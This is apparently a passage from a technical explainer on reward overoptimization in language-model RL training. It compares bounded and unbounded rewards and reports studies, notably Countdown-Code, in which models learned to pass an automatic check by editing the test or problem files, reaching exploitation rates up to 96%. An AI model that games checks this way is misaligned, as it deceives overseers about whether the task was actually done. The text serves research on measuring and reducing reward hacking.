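The earlier error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ shows why. If the scores are shifted so that the average proxy reward under π₀ is 0, and β is 1, the objective starts at 0.5. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in a hundred thousand increases the average by about 15 and adds only 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. The sigmoid of 15 is almost exactly 1, so after the KL penalty the objective is 0.9997, although nearly all the responses are the same as before.

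If the true reward is an independent standard normal variable, a policy that selects only for true reward can raise this objective to at most 0.53, because beyond that point the KL penalty grows faster than the sigmoid.

The objective cannot exceed 1, so a policy within 0.001 of 1 must have D ≤ 0.001. The square-root limit applied to V then bounds the policy's true gain by √0.002, or about 0.045 points.

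The same trick fails when the sigmoid applies to each response separately. An error of a million counts for at most 1, so raising its probability to one in a hundred thousand adds at most 0.00001 to the average. The KL penalty of 0.0003 is larger, so the policy scores worse than π₀.

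## Training experiments with bounded rewards

Researchers have long bounded rewards, for example when training agents to play Atari games. In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained language models on the log-sigmoid reward, which is bounded only from above. Fu and colleagues then compared several bounded and unbounded rewards in the same training setup and tracked whether the responses improved.

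### Raw, clipped and squashed rewards compared

Their main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback-Binarized, a preference dataset. They also trained Llama3-8B and used a second dataset, HH-RLHF. They trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, which gave the reference policy, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. They then ran PPO for one pass through the data and tested the policy ten times during the run. In each test, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged how often the policy's response beat the reference policy's, and they used this win rate as a stand-in for the true reward.

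With the raw reward, the proxy reward kept rising, but the win rate rose only until the proxy reward reached about 6 and then collapsed. When a user asked for a price comparison between the Caribbean and Las Vegas, one over-trained policy praised Caribbean beaches at length and never mentioned a price.

The table shows win rates against the reference policy after one pass, on a separate benchmark of general instructions called AlpacaEval 2.0.

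| Reward used in training | Bounds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.4% |
| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | None | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | Moving floor and ceiling | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred at the 85th percentile | Ceiling only | 53.8% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 70.9% |
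| Sigmoid, centred on reference responses | 0 to 1 | 75.4% |

The clipped reward was bounded above and below at every moment, but it still failed completely, probably because its ceiling rose with the running mean of the policy's scores, so a still higher score always earned more. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem. When Fu and colleagues capped scores at 5, below the level where the decline began, the win rate went up and the proxy reward went down.

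Every run produced a good policy at some point. At their best checkpoints, the first five methods in the table had win rates between 69% and 72%, adjusted for response length, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, the centred sigmoid, does not improve on this peak. A developer who checked the true reward often enough could have stopped the raw-reward run in time, and the centred sigmoid mainly gave the developer longer to stop. When the researchers continued training for a second pass, the centred sigmoid's win rate remained steady, while the win rate of the min–max method fell.

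### Bounding the reward or raising the penalty

Increasing the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the win rate and lowered the proxy reward, as the fixed ceiling did. The centred sigmoid reached about the same proxy reward as the run with β = 0.1 but had a higher win rate.

A larger β reduces the incentive for higher scores by the same factor at every score, while a sigmoid reduces it more the further a response scores above the reference response. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.045 when the response scores 3 points more, and 0.007 when it scores 5 points more. For small differences in score around those levels, applying the sigmoid is like multiplying β by 4, 22 and 150, respectively.

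Some of the other differences in the table may be due to scale. If the raw scores span 20 points, for example, min–max rescaling acts much like a twentyfold increase in β. The log-sigmoid is also more similar to the centred sigmoid than one would expect from its results. If the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the sigmoid is centred at their mean, the log-sigmoid's slope is between 2.6 and 3.0 times the sigmoid's for every response above that mean. With the same β, the log-sigmoid so rewards better-than-average responses roughly as the sigmoid would with a third of the penalty. A larger β for the log-sigmoid might have closed much of the gap.

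### Centring and late saturation

Fu and colleagues also tried a hyperbolic tangent, steeper sigmoids and a polynomial shaped like a sigmoid. Each did better when they first subtracted the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and one reference per prompt was enough. This centring did not help much on its own, since a centred but unbounded reward had a far lower win rate than the centred sigmoid.

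Without centring, when every response to a prompt gets a high score, those scores start on the flat part of the sigmoid, where the differences in reward between responses nearly vanish.

Another bounded function rose slowly at low scores and steeply at high ones, then levelled off abruptly. Its win rate lagged early in training, and the policy later began to exploit the reward model. This may be because the function offers its largest incentives at high scores, where the reward model is least reliable. The sigmoid of the centred score is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response beats the reference response. This estimate tracked the win rate measured by the judge up to about 0.8, after which the win rate dropped. An estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.39 points above the reference, where the sigmoid is already flattening.

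The range-based limit, B√(D/2), is the same for any two reward functions that give the error the same range, even if one saturates early and the other late. That difference mattered a great deal in these runs.

Bounding the reward also made training more stable, for reasons that have little to do with exploitation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make this harder. The effect was clearest with A2C, a simpler method that also uses a critic. With the raw reward on Gemma2-2B, the proxy reward first rose from 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is exploitation. The proxy reward then dropped to 1.7, which exploitation would not cause, and the win rate ended at 40%. With the centred sigmoid, the win rate stayed near 74%.

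The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, which undoes any linear rescaling. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. With the centred sigmoid, the win rate also declined, but less, ending near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84% against 81%.

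### The cost of a flat reward

PPO, A2C and GRPO all learn from differences between the rewards of responses that the policy currently writes. If those rewards are nearly equal, the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower bound on how long learning takes. For any reward function, including the true reward, the time needed to raise its average by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

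(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is calculated from the training reward for each prompt under the starting policy, then averaged over prompts. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The constant depends on the model, the maximum response length, β and the size of the increase. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It relies mainly on the fact that when the variance is low, the gradient and its higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

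The theorem lets us calculate how much leaving out the centring can increase the minimum time. Suppose the scores for every prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. Their sigmoids have a variance of 0.043 if the scores average 0, but 0.00018 if they average 5. This variance is about 250 times smaller, and it makes the minimum time about six times as long.

Razin and colleagues tested the effect of reward variance on Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models that correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the starting model's responses and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. They also made a copy of the true reward, with a variance of 0.11, that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between responses, much as squashing does.

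Training on the compressed true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the uncompressed true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, the correlation between a reward's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, while the correlation for its accuracy on the starting model's responses was −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are rough because there were so few reward models. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because under the learned reward models the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

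Saturation therefore slows exploitation at scores where the reward model no longer tracks quality, but it also slows useful learning on prompts where the reward model still does.

### Passing a test without doing the task

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This reward needs no clipping or squashing, and some methods, such as DAPO, use it without a KL penalty. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment in which such a check can be wrong. The model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns both its solution and the files used to test that solution, so it can pass by changing the test or the problem. A separate calculation, hidden from the model during training, determines whether it solved the original problem.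 The proxy reward and the true reward are therefore both known exactly, and the proxy error is 1 whenever the model passes without solving the original problem.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models with GRPO on 4,000 problems. Two of the models learned to exploit the check through reinforcement learning alone. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was exploiting it in about 60% of its responses by the end of training. The other six models improved at the task itself.

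The result changed when the researchers first trained those six models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the check, about 1.2% of which had passed by exploiting it. After this imitation stage, the models still almost never exploited the check. Reinforcement learning then raised the exploitation rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 85.0% when it sampled responses normally, and to 96.3% when it always chose the most likely next token. Its true reward fell as this rate rose. Llama3.1-8B hardly exploited the check after the same training.

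In 96% of responses the error was 1, so the average error was close to the largest possible with rewards between 0 and 1. Bounding the rewards did not prevent any of this error.

The exploitation rates also give a lower bound on the KL divergence. If the 7B model exploited the check 1% of the time before reinforcement learning, then reaching 85% required a divergence of at least 3.49 nats. At that divergence, the limit based on the range alone is a vacuous 1.32. With the Kearns–Saul value of σ for a 1% error, 0.327, the limit is 0.86, just above the exploited error of 0.84. The true divergence was probably larger, since training changes much else about a response.

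None of this was necessary to pass the check. Suppose the starting model solves a problem half the time and exploits the check 1% of the time. The nearest policy that always passes roughly doubles both probabilities, so it exploits the check only 2% of the time. Its divergence from the starting model is 0.67 nats, at which the limit on the exploited error would be 0.38. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also preserves the 50-to-1 ratio of solutions to exploits, because both earn the same reward. Actual training went much further, probably because one exploit works on every problem, while each honest solution has to be found separately.

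Several changes to the training reduced exploitation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploiting examples from the imitation data, the exploitation rate stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any method they tried. They also tested penalties that cut the reward for an exploited pass from 1 to between 0.75 and 0.25. These penalties reduce the error itself, so they lower B as well as the incentive to exploit. They kept exploitation below 20% while the true reward continued to improve. Explicit instructions not to tamper with the test also kept exploitation below 20%, but the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero, so a small exploited error does not by itself mean that the model is doing the task.

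*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same environment but raises the share of demonstrations that exploit the check to 10%. It measures exploitation by the average proxy error, which is the gap between the average proxy reward and the average true reward. Its training method, VARL, adds a second model to distinguish the policy's responses from the demonstrations. The policy trained this way was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, and it exploited the check very little. One possible explanation in the paper is that once an exploit becomes common, the second model classifies it as typical of the policy and lowers its reward.

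### Measuring the limit in a training run

The square-root limit is a theorem, so no training run can refute it. An experiment could show whether a σ estimated before training was large enough, and how much of the permitted error is exploited during training. To do this, it would have to measure the true reward, σ and the whole-response D together, and none of these experiments measures all three.

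The results of Fu and colleagues give most of the exploited error, which is one side of the inequality. The centred sigmoid is the reward model's estimate of the probability of beating a response from the reference policy, and the win rate is the judge's. Both average one half under the reference policy, apart from ties, so if the judge's preference is taken as the true reward, the gap between them during training is the exploited error. For example, if the reward model's estimate averaged 0.9 and the win rate were 60%, the exploited error would be 0.3. But Fu and colleagues do not report D or σ, and if all we know is that the error lies between −1 and 1, the limit rules nothing out once D reaches 0.5 nats.

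Razin and colleagues track both the proxy and true rewards and compare policies by their KL divergence from the starting model. They report the variance of each reward, but σ depends on the difference between the two. For the reward model with a variance of 0.63, the published figures are consistent with any standard deviation of the error from 0.29 to 1.30, and σ can be larger than that standard deviation.

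Earlier experiments found that reward grew with the square root of KL, but this does not fill the gap. Aminian and colleagues describe it as a result for policies that optimize the true reward, where there is no proxy error to exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* states the inequality for a bounded error, but its numerical examples are small invented distributions.

Countdown-Code would be convenient for a full test. Its true reward is exact. A researcher could estimate σ for each problem from how often the starting model passes the check without a solution, and estimate D from the trained model's responses.
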